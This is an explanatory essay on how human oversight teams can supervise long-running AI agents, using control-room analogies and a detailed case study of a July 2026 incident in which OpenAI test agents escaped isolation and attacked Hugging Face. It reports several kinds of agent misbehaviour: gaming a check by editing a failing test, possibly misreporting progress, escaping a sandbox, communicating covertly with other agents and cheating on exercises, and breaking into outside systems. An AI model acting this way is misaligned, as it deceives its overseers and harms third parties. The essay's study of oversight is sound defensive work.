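# Organizing human teams to supervise long-running autonomous AI agents

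## What does it take to supervise AI agents that run for days?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools and choosing its own steps. A coding agent fixing a fault, for instance, opens the relevant files, changes some lines, runs the program's tests, reads the errors and tries again until the tests pass or it needs something from a person. In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that its coding agent generally took around 20 actions before needing human input, about twice as many as six months earlier. Some jobs now last far longer. In *Agents Prompt People*, an October 2026 episode of the Latent Space podcast, the head of AI at the finance firm Arca discusses agent workflows that span days.

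A long-running agent is one whose task or deployment outlasts one person's working shift. Unless someone else takes over when the person who started it goes home, nobody is responsible for it. An oversight team is the group of people who share that responsibility. They have to notice what a set of agents is doing, understand it, and correct it where necessary. Few experiments have studied such teams. Most of what people know about organizing them comes from spaceflight, aviation and computer security, where shifts of people have supervised complicated systems for decades, and from figures that AI companies have begun to publish about their own agents.

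### A four-day migration

Suppose a company wants to move its billing software from an old programming language to a newer one, which programmers call a migration. This is a realistic job for agents, since *The Agent Workforce Kit*, a newsletter guide, lists translating whole codebases among the jobs fleets of agents do at Anthropic (Dominguez, 2026). An engineer, Ines, starts twelve coding agents at nine on Monday morning and expects them to finish by nine on Friday. Each agent takes one part of the program (invoices, refunds, tax and so on), translates it, tests it and adds it to a shared copy. Ines is the task owner because she gave the agents their goal and answers for the result.

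Much of her influence comes before the agents start. She writes the goal, which is that the new program must produce the same invoices as the old one, to the cent. She also sets permissions, which matter because they limit the agents even when she isn't watching. The agents may read the old code, change the shared copy and use a test database of invented customers, but they can't access the live billing system.

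While the agents run, Ines can watch them through a progress page, their logs and the code. On Monday afternoon the tax agent stops to ask whether the new program should round half-cents the way the old one does, which looks like a mistake. Ines answers. On Tuesday she sees that the refunds agent is translating a feature the company plans to drop, and she redirects it. On Wednesday she discovers that the invoice agent changed a failing test instead of fixing the faulty code, so she stops the agent. On Friday she runs the old and new programs on the same test customers, reads a sample of the code, and decides whether the company should switch over.

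Engineers called this arrangement supervisory control long before AI agents existed. A person sets goals for an automated system, the system handles the moment-to-moment control, and the person checks on it from time to time and steps in when necessary. Thomas Sheridan, the engineer most closely associated with the idea, divided the supervisor's job into planning, teaching the machine what to do, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the outcome. Ines's week fits his list well. The main addition is answering agents' questions about what a goal meant, which an autopilot's operator rarely has to do.

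Supervisors still have work to do after they hand over the moment-to-moment tasks. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) draws on cognitive systems engineering, a branch of safety science that began in the early 1980s. The field's main idea, according to Hochstein, is that new automation gives people a different kind of work, some of it entirely new.

### Why one person is not enough

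Ines's first difficulty is that the agents keep running when she is away. The run lasts 96 hours, from nine on Monday to nine on Friday, and she works 32 of them. The invoice agent could just as easily have changed its test at two in the morning. If the twelve agents never stop, they run for a total of 1,152 hours, or 36 for every hour she works.

That is well above the averages AI companies report, though those averages have risen quickly. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. Before June, its agents' total running time was less than the total human working time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the figure to 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day. The figure includes agents running in parallel and subagents, which are agents started by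 other agents. It measures only running time, so an agent that runs for six hours without making progress adds as much as one that solves the problem in that time.

OpenAI's figures on interventions are more useful for supervision. The company used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at its researchers' tasks, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed for them. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group had involved at least one intervention. The hours are an estimate of human time and don't measure how long the agent ran. The analysis covers only tasks whose outcome the classifier could establish, and a count of interventions can't show which tasks would have failed without one. Still, OpenAI found that more complex tasks needed more steering, and a migration is much more complex than an afternoon's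 work.

The most detailed picture of people working among many agents comes from *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which combined personnel records, agent logs, calendars and 17 interviews. It found that by August 2026, interactive agents were running for six hours for every hour that employees worked. Dominguez adds that the ratio was 19 to 1 in the research groups.

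These ratios use different definitions from OpenAI's, so comparing the two doesn't show that Anthropic's researchers use six times as many agents. Park (2026), in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean summary of the study, explains that Anthropic counted only the sessions that employees ran themselves, added subagents together, left out waits of more than 30 minutes, and assumed a 40-hour week for every employee. Fully autonomous agents were not counted and would add to the total. If employees work 55 hours a week, a ratio of six to one falls to a little over four to one.

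Within those interactive sessions, about 80% of the elapsed time was spent waiting for a person. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) takes its title from one employee's description of the job. A waiting agent usually does no harm beyond delaying the work, so the 80% isn't necessarily a sign of neglect, and Hochstein notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A lower number could mean that people answer faster, or that they have told their agents to stop asking, which should worry an oversight team much more than the waiting.

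Then there is the reading. Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long an employee would need to read everything their own agents write in a week, and Hochstein lists the results by department:

| Department | Hours to read one week of agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
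| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

The engineers' figure of 424 hours is more than twice the 168 hours in a week. It represents about 6.4 million words per person, assuming 0.75 words per token (the unit of text in which models produce their output) and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. A task owner can surely skip some of this, such as intermediate working, so the estimate overstates the reading needed. But 250 words a minute is a pace for ordinary prose, and checking that code is correct takes far longer than reading it, so the estimate also leaves out some of the time needed. It is hard to say which error is larger, but it hardly matters, because an engineer who skipped nine-tenths of the output would still have about 42 hours of reading, a full working week.

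Anthropic's employees have responded with what the study calls meta-work, which includes writing standing instructions for agents, setting agents to review other agents, and building dashboards to track the work. Meta-work rose from 10% of interactive sessions in the fall of 2025 to 22% in the spring of 2026, and Hochstein gives 29% for the infrastructure group, the highest of any group. The measure is rough because an automated classifier produced it from one-line summaries of 2,000 chats, as Park explains. It also counts sessions rather than working time.

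Reassuringly, engineers deleted or reverted agent-written code about as often as code they had written by hand in the same month and directory. But this measure covers only the next 90 days, and engineers revert only the faults they find, so a fault in code that nobody has read can easily go unnoticed for longer.

All of this is internal data from two companies that sell agents. Anthropic published only aggregates, so outsiders can't reproduce its results, and the company tripled in size within a year, which makes those results hard to compare over time. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. According to the interviewees, AI tended to pay off most where a company had redesigned jobs and workplaces to suit it. But these companies are Anthropic's customers, and interviews about the value of AI can't establish how well anyone supervises it.

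Ines doesn't have enough hours or read fast enough to keep up. One person can follow only so many agents, whatever tools she has. Colleagues could take over at night, and one of them might know the database better than she does. But a second person has to learn what the first knows, and must not assume that the first is watching.

### Three older kinds of control room

Mission control supervises a spacecraft and its crew from the ground. Each flight controller watches one area, such as power or trajectory, and a flight director makes the final decisions. The International Space Station has had people on board continuously since November 2000, with controllers on duty day and night, so the work has had to continue through thousands of shift changes. Controllers know the station mainly through the data it transmits, much as Ines knows her agents through logs.

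Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. Each controller or small team handles one block of airspace, called a sector, and passes each aircraft to the next sector as it leaves. Supervisors can split a sector in two when traffic builds up and merge sectors when it drops at night. Pilots fly the aircraft without the controller's help most of the time, but the controller has limited attention for tracking many aircraft at once. Ines has a similar problem, and she also has to keep twelve agents from interfering with each other's work in the same files.

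A security operations center, or SOC, monitors an organization's computers for attacks, usually around the clock. Its analysts receive more alerts than they can investigate in depth, so they sort through them, close most and pass the serious ones to more experienced colleagues. Their work is probably the closest existing equivalent to supervising AI agents, because they also read records of what software did and have to allow for records that mislead. But SOC analysts are looking for intruders, who shouldn't be on the network at all, whereas Ines's agents have her permission to be there, and she has to tell their bad work from their good work.

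### Situational awareness

People in these jobs depend on what researchers call situational awareness. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how people work with complex systems, set out the standard account in 1995. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) restates its three levels: perceiving the cues that matter for the task, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next.

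Suppose Ines sits down on Tuesday morning and sees that nine agents are running, two are waiting and one has finished. This is perception, and a decent progress page is enough to provide it. She then opens the two waiting sessions and realizes that both agents are stuck on the same old date format, so the whole invoicing part is blocked. This is comprehension. Projection is working out that four more agents will reach code with the same dates by evening, and that she should decide how to handle them now. A supervisor can have perfect perception and still lack comprehension and projection.

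Team members don't all need to know everything, but Lou and colleagues say they do need compatible understandings of the goals, the conditions and the likely future. People build these by training together, briefing one another, and comparing what they expected with what happened. The theory assumes that repeated comparison brings their understandings closer together. Lou and colleagues doubt that this still works when one teammate is an AI agent, because an agent can revise its plan halfway through a task, and an update to its model, instructions or memory can change how the "same" agent behaves from one session to the next. A person and an agent might agree at every check-in while the person gradually loses control of the work. The paper is a theoretical commentary without an experiment, and it deals with one person and one agent, so how the problem would play out in a team of people is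 unknown. It does suggest that projection will be the hardest level to keep. Ines can find out where an agent is now, but it may drop the plan she would need to predict where it will be in three hours.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The biggest difference from air traffic control is that a supervisor can pause most agents, which makes the oversight team's job easier. A controller who loses track of the traffic has to recover while the aircraft keep moving, whereas Ines can halt all twelve agents at two in the morning and restart them after breakfast. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face. But pausing some agents can cause problems. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it in a worse state than either the old one or the new one, and stopping an agent that runs a live service takes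 the service down. Someone also has to notice the trouble first and have the right to stop the agent.

An agent's speed makes it harder to supervise. Momentum keeps an airliner's position over the next minute within narrow limits that a controller can learn. An agent has no comparable constraint on what it does next, and it can edit dozens of files in the time Ines takes to read one. This weakens any lesson from aviation that relies on a person seeing a problem develop and stepping in before it matters. In the migration, the permissions Ines set on Monday may protect the live billing system better than anyone watching the agent on Wednesday.

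Agents may also misreport their work. Spacecraft sensors can fail, but they do take measurements, whereas an agent's progress summary is text from the same model that did the work. If the model misunderstood the task, the summary will probably contain the same misunderstanding. Lou and colleagues warn that a coherent account can hide how poorly the evidence supports it. They add that people judge many outputs by whether they suit the purpose, so there may be no clear right answer to check against. The invoice agent's report that all tests pass would have been true, but Ines would not have learned from it that the agent had changed a test. She needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent, such as a record of every changed file, or tests that the agents can't edit.

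Lastly, Ines's twelve agents are copies of one model. Twelve pilots have different training and habits, so when one misreads an instruction, the other eleven will most likely read it correctly. But if the model misreads the old date format, all twelve agents may do so on the same night, in every part of the program. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure. Agreement between the agents is therefore weak evidence that they are right, because a thirteenth copy reviewing their work may well make the same mistake and approve it.

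## What did the July 2026 OpenAI incident show about human response?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents ExploitGym, a collection of 898 hacking exercises, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see how capable the models were. It intended each agent to work alone and offline. But the agents found flaws in a server they shared, used it to leave each other messages and reach the internet, and then looked for ways to cheat on the exercises. Most of the attack came from an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

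People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble at least three times before the break-in, and each time the agents kept running or were soon running again. The incident is direct evidence about how people supervise AI agents, but it is a single case, and an unusual one because few companies ask their agents to do any hacking.

Almost everything public about the human decisions comes from OpenAI itself. Two investigations came out on August 26. OpenAI's technical report lists the key events to the minute, and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) summarizes the findings. The other investigation was by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety lab. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) drew on six days at OpenAI's offices and conversations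 with nine researchers. OpenAI's response was outside its scope, and nearly all its material dates from July 7 to 13, a limit that Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also points out.

### Who knew what, and when

| Date (2026) | What happened | What people at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in training leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file | No sign that anyone noticed |
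| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the shared server | Around this time, one internal team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | Agents gain administrator control of the server, and a security tool raises an alert | Responders trace the activity to ExploitGym and see the message board, but on-call staff advise that the run needn't stop |
| July 4–6 | The agents' activity crashes the server | Responders discover the administrator-level break-in and rebuild the server, but their leaders don't know about the message board |
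| July 7 | ExploitGym starts again | OpenAI has approved the restart |
| July 8 | Agents get back onto the internet and start a new message board | No alert on record |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, which locks them out on July 13 | No alert on record |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | No sign that anyone connects it with the tests |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer | Staff want to know whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
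| July 19 | A security tool raises another alert | Responders trace it to ExploitGym and begin stopping the runs |
| July 20 | Responders find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| July 23 | Staff report that all work with the research model's family has stopped | The company has locked down the models |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and its derivatives | |
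| July 29 | OpenAI shuts down one more checkpoint, a saved copy from the same family | Staff had missed it until then |

### The warnings before the attack

The earliest warning may have come from two employees who emailed top executives. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The Straits Times, 2026), a reprinted New York Times article, dates the emails to months before the incident. According to passages quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), the two worried that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly to release the models on time, and the employees said no extra security measures followed. The New York Times saw the messages, but its sources are anonymous and neither investigation mentions the emails. If the account is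 right, the warning had already reached people who could act on it, so better escalation (passing a problem to someone with more expertise or authority) would have made no difference, though a different decision by the executives might have.

In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of agents getting onto the internet without permission. OpenAI doesn't say which team this was, what it made of these findings, or whom it told. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know the board existed. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* concludes that OpenAI knew in late May. One team did know, but that was little use to OpenAI if the people responsible for responding hadn't heard.

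Wijk and colleagues report in a footnote that several researchers said the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. The footnote doesn't establish when the researchers learned of this.

This was probably the most valuable warning, because OpenAI began training the research model in May or June. The company later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing the systems around them, and that the agents did this more often as training went on. Serious cases of unauthorized communication also became more common. If whoever ran the training had learned what the team saw, they could have closed the route to the internet and stopped rewarding agents for using it. The model that OpenAI tested in July might then have behaved differently.

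On June 27, a security tool detected scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the shared server to leave each other messages and to reach other machines. The on-call staff, who are available when something goes wrong but don't watch continuously, advised that the run didn't need to stop. OpenAI doesn't say why, but a likely reason is that ExploitGym is a hacking test, so responders expected to see hacking once they had traced the alert to it. They also seem to have missed the most serious part, which was that agents had gained administrator control of the server the day before. In OpenAI's account, responders found the evidence only on July 5.

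"Advised" suggests that someone else had the final say, but OpenAI doesn't identify that person or say whether the advice reached them. Stopping the run would probably have prevented the July outage, but not necessarily the attack, since OpenAI could have restarted the evaluation a week later with the same model. To prevent the attack, the responders also needed to tell whoever trained and tested the model that its agents were cooperating when they should have been working alone.

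The outage got a much stronger response. According to OpenAI's table, responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on July 5 and brought a rebuilt server online about five and a half hours later, at 01:16. They removed the password the agents had shared, blocked the route to administrator control, and reported the flaw to the company that makes the server software. But they treated the problem as a compromised server and fixed the server. Their leaders didn't know about the message board, even though responders had found it eight days earlier.

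The rebuild also erased the board, which OpenAI's report describes as a side effect. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) makes the erasure sound deliberate and says the company thought it had fixed the problem, based on a conference talk OpenAI gave three weeks before the report. The report's account is less flattering to OpenAI. A leader who knew about the board could at least have asked what the agents had been telling each other.

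Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI approved a restart on July 7 and that researchers then launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for several days. Nobody has said who gave the approval or what they knew. Someone who knew that the agents had been sharing methods with each other for weeks might have started with a small, closely watched run.

### From the break-in to the last shutdown

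The rebuilt server didn't stop the agents for long. The first agents that Wijk and colleagues studied started at around 21:00 UTC on July 7, and by 00:06 the next day agents had reached an outside website. OpenAI records no alert from then until July 19. During that time, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. None of them told a person, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in about 1,300 transcripts of an agent considering it.

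Around 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that an AI classifier had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, but they don't know what it was, and OpenAI's report doesn't mention it. If someone at OpenAI stopped the agents on purpose, there is no record of them telling anyone why. If the cause was an automatic limit or a crash, the attack shrank by luck. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents the next day.

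Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police before it learned that OpenAI's models were responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). On July 16, it announced that it had suffered an unusually automated attack. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

By then OpenAI had part of the evidence, having dealt with agents breaking into its own server less than two weeks earlier. Hugging Face's investigation found another part, the address of an OpenAI server, though it isn't clear whether it had done so by July 17. Asking whether any of the attack had come from OpenAI might have exposed the connection three days sooner. That would have been too late to help Hugging Face, but OpenAI's agents were still attacking OpenAI's own systems.

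The alert that finally led to a shutdown came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, but responders didn't begin stopping the runs until 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, at 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, including credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. At 16:48 an agent created an administrator account. Some of the agents that day ran on a different model and used keys that earlier agents had left behind, so shutting down only the original research model wouldn't have been enough. OpenAI has since told responders to pause an activity if they can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes. On July 19, that rule could have stopped the agents before they reached the secrets.

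OpenAI made the connection with Hugging Face on July 20 and went public on July 21. Staff reported on July 23 that all work with the model family had stopped, but OpenAI says it halted all training and use of the research model on July 25 and doesn't explain how the two dates fit together. On July 29, it found and shut down the last checkpoint, which had been handling little traffic. Most likely, nobody had a complete list of where the models were running. A team with the authority to stop an agent can still fail to do so if it doesn't know the agent exists.

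### What the investigations leave out

Neither investigation reveals how many people were on call, which teams they belonged to, or how long their shifts were. It isn't clear whether the same people responded on June 27 and July 5, or whether the first group left notes that the second could have read. Nobody has said whether any named person was responsible for watching the ExploitGym runs. For July 19, OpenAI gives the time of the alert but not when someone first looked at it, so the five and a half hours could have been mostly waiting or mostly investigation, which would need different fixes.

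These gaps are more frustrating because so many of the events fell on weekends. June 27 was a Saturday. The server crashed late on Saturday, July 4, a US public holiday, and the alert followed on Sunday. Agents also got into Hugging Face on a Saturday. The July 19 alert arrived on a Sunday, at 5:03 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. This doesn't prove that OpenAI was short of staff, because its responders may work in several time zones and three alerts are a small sample. But the dates make weekend cover an obvious thing to ask about, and the public record doesn't show what cover OpenAI had.

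Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains none of its employees' reasoning. This is the most serious omission for understanding the human response, since other teams could probably learn more from the reasoning behind the June 27 advice than from the rest of the timeline. OpenAI says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its detection and response.

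### Competing explanations

Many people blame the models, and there is plenty of evidence that they were misaligned, meaning they pursued their task in ways their developers didn't want. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and then did it anyway. When the attack began, 533 agents were already active on the message board, and more than 90% of them joined in. OpenAI also found that 93% of the exercises discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had ever solved, so the agents seem to have turned to cheating mainly when they were stuck. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI is wrong to treat this behavior as a mostly ordinary problem.

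Still, misalignment explains why the agents attacked, but not why people left them running. The agents worked hard to fool the automated scorer and get past security checks, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that they tried to hide from people. The investigators relied on AI to read most of the transcripts and admit that it may have missed things. If they are right, though, a person who had looked in the right place would have seen what was happening, as people did in May and June.

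Another explanation is poor isolation. OpenAI connected agents that were meant to be offline to an online server and gave them all the same password for it. Better isolation would have protected Hugging Face even with nobody awake at OpenAI, which is a strong argument for improving it. OpenAI had tested the setup, and the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about. That is a reasonable defense for the first escape in May, but a weaker one for July, when OpenAI put the same kind of agents back behind a repaired version of a barrier they had already broken.

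OpenAI partly blames missing monitoring. It already had software that checked its coding agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, but didn't run it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI made it after using what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors. Still, there was clearly a gap in monitoring, since agents spent eleven days on the internet, from July 8 to July 19, without triggering a recorded alert. The two employees' emails complained about this kind of gap, if the Times reported them accurately.

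The June 27 alert worked and responders correctly identified its source, so the problem was how they responded, which more monitoring wouldn't have fixed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasizes that OpenAI failed to act on the signs, and The Stack's *As a viral post claims OpenAI fostered a secret AI civilization* criticizes it for failing to act on the late-May sighting. OpenAI partly agrees, conceding in its technical report that some early signals "could" have led to an earlier response. In the summary published the same day, it says they "should" have.

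The bigger failures were in interpreting the signs and passing them on, not in speed. Responders rebuilt a server in an afternoon on July 5, and the response could fairly be called slow only on July 19, if then. One team saw forbidden internet access, another found the message board, and a third approved the restart, apparently without anyone connecting these events. Each may have assumed that someone else was handling the problem, though nothing on record confirms this.

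The record supports all four explanations to some degree, but OpenAI had the most chances to change the outcome in its response. If its current monitor had been running in July, it would have paged someone by July 10. That person would have faced the same decision the on-call staff faced on June 27, during a hacking test in which activity that looked like hacking was expected.

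## Who should do what on an oversight team?

OpenAI hasn't said who had the power to stop the ExploitGym run on June 27, and the on-call staff may not have known. Mission control, air traffic control, security operations centers and emergency services decide who has this kind of authority before anything goes wrong. They divide the work differently, and each approach has weaknesses that an oversight team could easily copy.

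### Mission control

The flight director sits in a front room with the controllers, who each watch one system. Specialists in a back room support each controller by following the same system in more detail. *NASA/MOD Operations Impacts from Shuttle Program* (Mattes, FitzPatrick and colleagues, 2011) compares this to a military hierarchy, with the director in charge of the front room and the front room in charge of the back.

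They describe a problem that moved up this chain in December 1988, about an hour after the shuttle Atlantis landed. The shuttle was still cooling itself with ammonia while a ground crew prepared to connect a cooling cart. In the back room, the thermal officer noticed that the ammonia system had switched to its backup controller. Either the coolant was too cold or the main controller had failed, and the coolant took 45 seconds to reach a sensor that could show which. The coolant was too cold, and in another 45 seconds it would reach a heat exchanger, where it could freeze the water inside, burst the exchanger and leave the shuttle with no cooling.

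The thermal officer alerted the cooling controller in the front room, and mission control radioed an order to shut off both coolant loops. Nobody on the shuttle responded. The thermal officer saw that nothing had happened and wondered whether the cooling controller and the flight director were arguing about it. The cooling controller assumed the crew was acting on the order and had moved on to the recovery procedures. Mission control repeated the call, and this time it got through. The astronaut on board shut off the loops with seconds to spare.

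The ground crew's cart and the ammonia system had been running at the same time. The cooling controller had to go through the flight director and then the ground crew's commander to speak to the people operating the cart. NASA later gave the controller a direct line to them. It also changed its rules so that mission control stayed in charge until the handover to ground cooling was complete, even if the crew had already left.

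Flight controllers and a trainer wrote the paper and chose cases that ended well, so it can't show how often this structure fails. But this case is a useful warning that whoever orders an agent to stop needs to check that it has stopped.

### Air traffic control

For aircraft flying between airports, one controller in each sector talks to the pilots and keeps the aircraft apart, while an associate plans ahead and coordinates with neighboring sectors. If two airliners will cross at the same altitude in fifteen minutes, the associate spots this on a planning display, phones the next sector to agree on a new altitude for one of them, and tells the controller, who instructs the pilot. A supervisor decides when to open or merge these positions.

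The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, doesn't strictly separate these jobs. Under its *Team Position Responsibilities*, the whole team is responsible for its sector, and the tasks stay the same whether one, two or three people do them. This lets a small crew handle a quiet night, but a controller who works alone has to do all the tasks.

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an airliner about to land at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, collided with an Army helicopter, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. One controller was working two positions, one for airplanes using the runways and one for helicopters. Under the tower's procedures, the positions should normally have been separate at that hour, but the supervisor could merge them. The tower had staffed them separately for only about 80 minutes that day.

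The tower had enough people to split the helicopter and airplane positions, but one controller was handling both, according to *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026). Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the accident. About ten to fifteen minutes before the collision, the controller had ten aircraft, felt "a little overwhelmed" and thought about asking for a split. Then a helicopter left the area, and he didn't ask. Ninety seconds before the collision, he had twelve aircraft. If the positions had been split, he and his assistant would have had seven airplanes, and a colleague would have had the five helicopters.

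Two other people could have helped. The assistant was supposed to watch for conflicts, but she was writing down what the helicopters were doing. The supervisor had been working for more than four hours, over two of them as supervisor. The union contract guarantees controllers a break but doesn't cover supervisors. He told investigators that the tower had been handling one helicopter at a time. But the controller had between three and five helicopters each time the NTSB counted in the last 20 minutes, according to its final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

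The NTSB treats the merged positions as a cause of the accident, but not the main one. Its statement of probable cause begins with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, the FAA's failure to review the route and act on warnings, and the system's heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other. It also cites the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the airliner. It then lists the tower team's high workload from the merged positions and the lack of any process for judging risk as conditions changed. The investigators concluded that a separate helicopter controller "might" have given the crew an earlier and better warning, which does not establish that another controller would have prevented the collision.

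One controller told the NTSB that merging the positions cut down on back-and-forth between colleagues and helped him see the whole picture. Splitting a job always creates some coordination work, and on a quiet evening that may well be a greater burden than doing both parts alone. The mistake was to leave the positions merged by default. In 2023 the tower stopped requiring supervisors to log when they merged the positions, and in 2024 it stopped requiring them to log why. The NTSB now wants the FAA to require a written reason for merging positions and to limit how long supervisors can work without a break.

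### Security operations centers

Most descriptions of security operations centers (SOCs) put analysts in tiers. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, gives the usual version. Tier 1 sorts incoming alerts, tier 2 investigates the ones that look serious, and tier 3 does forensic work and searches for attackers the alerts missed.

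Sundaramurthy, Case and colleagues (2014), in *A Tale of Three Security Operation Centers*, placed students in three SOCs as working analysts for more than two months. At one company, 20 first-tier analysts and two second-tier analysts watched about 350,000 devices. A first-tier analyst had three minutes for each alert. Alerts that took longer went to a partner with time to look more closely, and the two swapped roles every two hours. Harder cases went to the second tier, and serious ones to a separate incident team.

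An analyst there once picked up an alert about a suspicious download. The analyst downloaded the file from the same website and ran it through several malware scanners, most of which identified it as malicious. The operations manager remembered that attackers had previously compromised the machines in that part of the network together, and told the analyst to check the neighboring machines. Several were sending and receiving suspicious traffic, and the incident team took over.

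Critics say that cases lose this kind of context as they move between tiers. London Loves Business' *From detection to resolution why ownership matters in SOC teams* argues that each handover causes delay and makes the next analyst rebuild the case from scratch. This is plausible, but the article is an opinion piece with no measurements of what analysts lose. A handover can also fail because the people receiving it do nothing. *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, an interview study, cites the breach of the retailer Target, in which a subsidiary's SOC passed on a warning and the main SOC didn't act.

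The other complaint is burnout in the first tier. Forrester's *Tear Down The Tiered Analyst System In The SOC* calls the first-tier job the worst in cybersecurity because it is repetitive and often boring, though many people enter the field through it. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reviews earlier research that links burnout to workload, weak support from managers and large numbers of false alarms. Another explanation is a vicious circle, probably made worse by strict tiers, in which managers don't trust junior analysts with difficult work, so the analysts never learn to do it or earn that trust.

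Some SOCs have therefore dropped the tiers. MSSP Alert's *Going Tierless the Benefits of a Flat SOC* recommends that all analysts, including junior ones, handle incidents from start to finish, but acknowledges that tiers can be more efficient in large operations. CISO Platform's *New Paper Future of the SOC SOC People Skills Not Tiers* supports dividing the work by skill, partly because SOCs no longer have enough people to look at every event.

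At the second company that Sundaramurthy and colleagues studied, all the analysts had the same job, and the more experienced ones took the more serious cases. But the company still relied on a first tier, because an outside contractor handled its tier 1 alerts. The third SOC, at a university, was probably too small to have tiers. It had only four analysts, who also managed firewalls and learned each other's jobs.

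The case for going tierless therefore rests mostly on practitioners' opinions. Better evidence will be hard to get because confidentiality agreements and security rules often keep researchers out of SOCs, as *Cyber Exodus* (2026) explains. An oversight team can still borrow the idea of having one person follow a case from start to finish, which is easy to try.

### Incident command

Fire agencies in California developed incident command in the 1970s, after crews from different agencies had struggled to work together on large wildfires. One person commands the incident, sets priorities and assigns people to tasks, but doesn't fight the fire. Software companies use a simpler version when a service fails.

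Suppose an online shop stops accepting payments at two in the morning. The on-call engineer declares an incident and takes command. A second engineer looks for the fault and is the only person allowed to change the system, so that two people don't make conflicting repairs. A third keeps managers and customers informed. If the commander is the only person who understands the payment software, they hand command to someone else, out loud, before starting the repair.

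Under incident command, whoever takes the commander's role is in charge, so a junior engineer can direct a senior one during an incident. This suits emergencies well. But incident command begins only when someone declares an incident, and it assigns nobody to keep watch before then. It wouldn't have helped OpenAI on June 27 unless the responders had already decided that the agents' message board was serious.

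### Five roles for supervising agents

Research on teams that include AI doesn't settle which of these structures would suit agents best. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) sorts 53 experimental papers into five types of team and questions whether findings from one type apply to another. The roles below are a proposal based on the older control rooms and on what went wrong at OpenAI.

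| Role | Duties | May decide alone | May not report to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task owner | Sets the goal, answers the agents' questions, accepts or rejects the result | To narrow or redirect the task, or pause their own agents | The decision-maker |
| Person on watch | Monitors the agents and responds to alerts for a set period | To pause any agent and call in an investigator | The owner of any task they are watching |
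| Investigator | Establishes what an agent did, using records it can't edit | What to examine, whom to question, and whether to pause related agents | The task owner, or the keeper of permissions if the case involves access |
| Decision-maker | Rules on whether a paused agent restarts, and on what conditions | To stop any agent, keep it stopped or restart it | The task owner, or anyone who answers for the deadline |
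| Keeper of permissions | Lists every running agent and what it can access, and issues passwords and keys | To reduce or cancel an agent's access | Any task owner |

The last column covers who sets a person's priorities and reviews their performance. The rule can only apply to immediate managers, because everyone in a small company eventually has the same boss. Someone who pauses an agent on Thursday may have to explain the missed Friday deadline, and if the task owner is their manager, they have a good reason to wait. A task owner shouldn't report to the decision-maker either, since the decision-maker would then have to answer for the deadline as well.

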